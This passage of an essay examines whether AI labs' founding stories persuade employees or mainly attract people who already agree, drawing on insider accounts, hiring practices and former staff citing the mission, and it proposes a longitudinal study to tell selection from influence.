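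The two studies also can't show what employees believe. Barkett says the method can't establish how readers receive the essays. One engineer might join Anthropic because of *Machines of Loving Grace*, while another might never have read it.

### What insiders report

The journalist Karen Hao interviewed current and former OpenAI employees for her book *Empire of AI* (2025). Wilfley and colleagues cite it for Altman's comparison of companies to religions and for Sutskever's redefinition of openness as something more like a spirit. In *From the AI company storybook*, Dahlgren draws on it to say that some labs see themselves as the good guys and other labs as the bad guys. Dahlgren also mentions that Sutskever used to chant "Feel the AGI" at company parties. These details show leaders trying to create a sense of shared purpose. They are weaker evidence that the leaders succeeded, since people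 can join in a chant without believing it.

French-Owen's account is useful because he was repeating a story about a time before he arrived. He wrote that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos", the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In his version, a group of scientists and tinkerers accidentally produced the most viral consumer app in history, then began selling to governments and businesses. ChatGPT's popularity did surprise OpenAI, but the word "accidentally" leaves out that OpenAI reportedly hurried to launch it before Anthropic could release its own chatbot.

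In their film, Anthropic's founders recall that the physicist Enrico Fermi resisted early concerns about nuclear bombs because the idea seemed crazy, while Leo Szilard took it seriously. The lesson is to trust a frightening idea even when respectable people dismiss it. This lesson helps a young company worried about AI, but it could also teach staff to discount critics who are right.

Insiders' accounts are also limited because some people could not speak freely. According to a report quoted in *William S's Shortform*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, OpenAI could keep former employees quiet by threatening equity worth life-changing sums. OpenAI released most of them from these terms in 2024. Before that, silence from former staff was poor evidence that they were content.

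### Quoting the mission against the company

Many employees who criticize a lab appeal to its own story. When Rosie Campbell left OpenAI in 2024, she told colleagues on Slack that the mission had always driven her and reminded them that it was not simply to "build AGI". Former employees also asked California's attorney general to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, which they called a "palpable threat" to the nonprofit mission (Goldman, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). At Google DeepMind, staff have cited the lab's mission and its old promises to oppose military contracts.

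Critics can use a mission statement effectively because the company has already agreed to it. An engineer who says that a release is immoral invites an argument about morality, but one who says that it breaks the Charter makes managers explain why it doesn't or admit that the Charter has changed. Because quoting the mission is a good way to persuade managers, it doesn't prove that the mission shaped the engineer's views. The engineer may have reached the conclusion independently and then chosen the words most likely to work.

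Not everyone who leaves makes this argument. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage thanked his managers and said he wanted to influence AI from outside the industry. Months later, he publicly objected to OpenAI's account of GPT-2.

Critics can use a lab's founding story to argue against its decisions, but the story gives them no power to change those decisions. OpenAI kept its nonprofit formally in control after two attorneys general intervened, which they could do because of what OpenAI had promised as a charity. DeepMind's staff had no comparable authority to appeal to, and their protests did not stop Google's agreement with the Pentagon.

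### Did the story persuade them, or attract them?

A reporter who visited Anthropic in 2023 found that "dread was a dominant theme". The reporter compared himself, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), to a food writer at a new restaurant whose kitchen staff would talk only about food poisoning. Anthropic's account of itself may have made its employees anxious about AI, but people who were already anxious may also have been the most likely to apply.

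There is good evidence that stories attract people. In the 2024 film, Daniela Amodei says OpenAI appealed to her because it was a nonprofit with a "big, lofty mission". In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, a policy commentator wrote that he took a job at OpenAI because he shared many of its leaders' objectives and values. At Stanford, Daniela Amodei described Anthropic's founders as "pre-selected" for their interest in safety, because they had already worked together on similar problems.

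Anthropic deliberately selects people through its culture interview, though the interview may be getting less effective. One candidate wrote on the anonymous site Blind that they had admitted they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Axios cites a Bloomberg report that some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for coaching. A candidate who cares only about money therefore has a reason to sound devoted to the mission, and can learn how from posts like this one or from a coach.

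In February Amodei said that everyone at Anthropic trusted their colleagues' motives. A source told Axios that by August he had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. He may have had different groups in mind. But if his doubts are justified, neither the interview nor his regular talks have fully solved the problem.

Selection can also explain why staff seem to agree with a story after years at a company. Those who stop believing it may leave, as Campbell did, so a survey of the remaining employees could overstate how persuasive the story was.

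### A study that could tell the difference

Outside researchers could separate selection from influence by questioning people before they start work and following them until after they leave. The questions should focus on decisions. For example, researchers could describe a model whose safety tests gave an unclear result and ask whether to release it, delay it or release it to a small group first. They should put several such cases to everyone, including people who turned down a job offer.

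| When | What to ask or observe | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting an offer, before the first day | Why they chose this lab, what they know of its founding, and how they would decide the cases | The views people bring with them |
| After one month | Similar cases, and which stories they have heard from whom | The effect of onboarding |
| After six and eighteen months | Similar cases, and whether they have reported problems or asked for delays | The effect of experience, including pay and promotion |
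| On leaving | Similar cases, and their reasons for going | Whether people who stay differ from people who leave |

Suppose 70% of long-serving staff at one lab would delay the model, compared with 50% at a rival. If 67% of the first lab's recruits and 50% of the rival's favor delay before their first day, most of the difference comes from who joins. If 50% of recruits at both labs favor it, something changes the first lab's recruits after they arrive.

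The cause might be pay or the example of colleagues rather than a story. To test the story's effect, the lab would have to vary what newcomers hear, as the information technology company in Sean Martin's experiment did. All newcomers would learn the same rules, but one group could hear the founding story during onboarding, a second could hear about a junior employee who held up a release, and a third could spend the same time practicing safety procedures.

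The researchers would then need to watch what people do. With newcomers' general consent, they could plant serious and trivial errors in practice safety reports and record who raises them. Including trivial errors would help show whether a story improves people's judgment or just makes them report everything. The researchers could also compare how often each group asks for more testing on real projects, though the comparison would be fair only if the groups had similar jobs.

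The labs hire enough people for such a study. If 20% of newcomers normally reported a serious error and the founding story raised this to 30%, researchers would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups would require fewer than 900 people, and OpenAI added about 2,000 in just over a year. But newcomers who start together will swap stories, so it would be safer to give everyone in a starting class the same version, which would require more people.

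The answers would have to be confidential, because recruits who have just passed a culture interview know which answers their employer prefers. An outside team would have to hold them and give the lab only totals. Even then, most newcomers would already know the founding story from the press, so the experiment would measure only the effect of hearing it again from the company.

An easier method would be to compare people hired before and after Anthropic began asking about the stock price. Two former employees told Axios that the company added the question later. But Anthropic also became much richer and more famous over those years, which would have changed who applied, so any difference between the two groups could be due to that change and not to the question.

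If founding stories mostly attract people who already agree with them, a lab that wanted more careful staff could rewrite its story, but the company would change slowly, as new people arrived and others left. Managers in a hurry would do better to change whom they promote and which delays they approve. If hearing a story changes how staff make decisions, what leaders say in a fortnightly talk deserves much closer scrutiny than outsiders can now give it.
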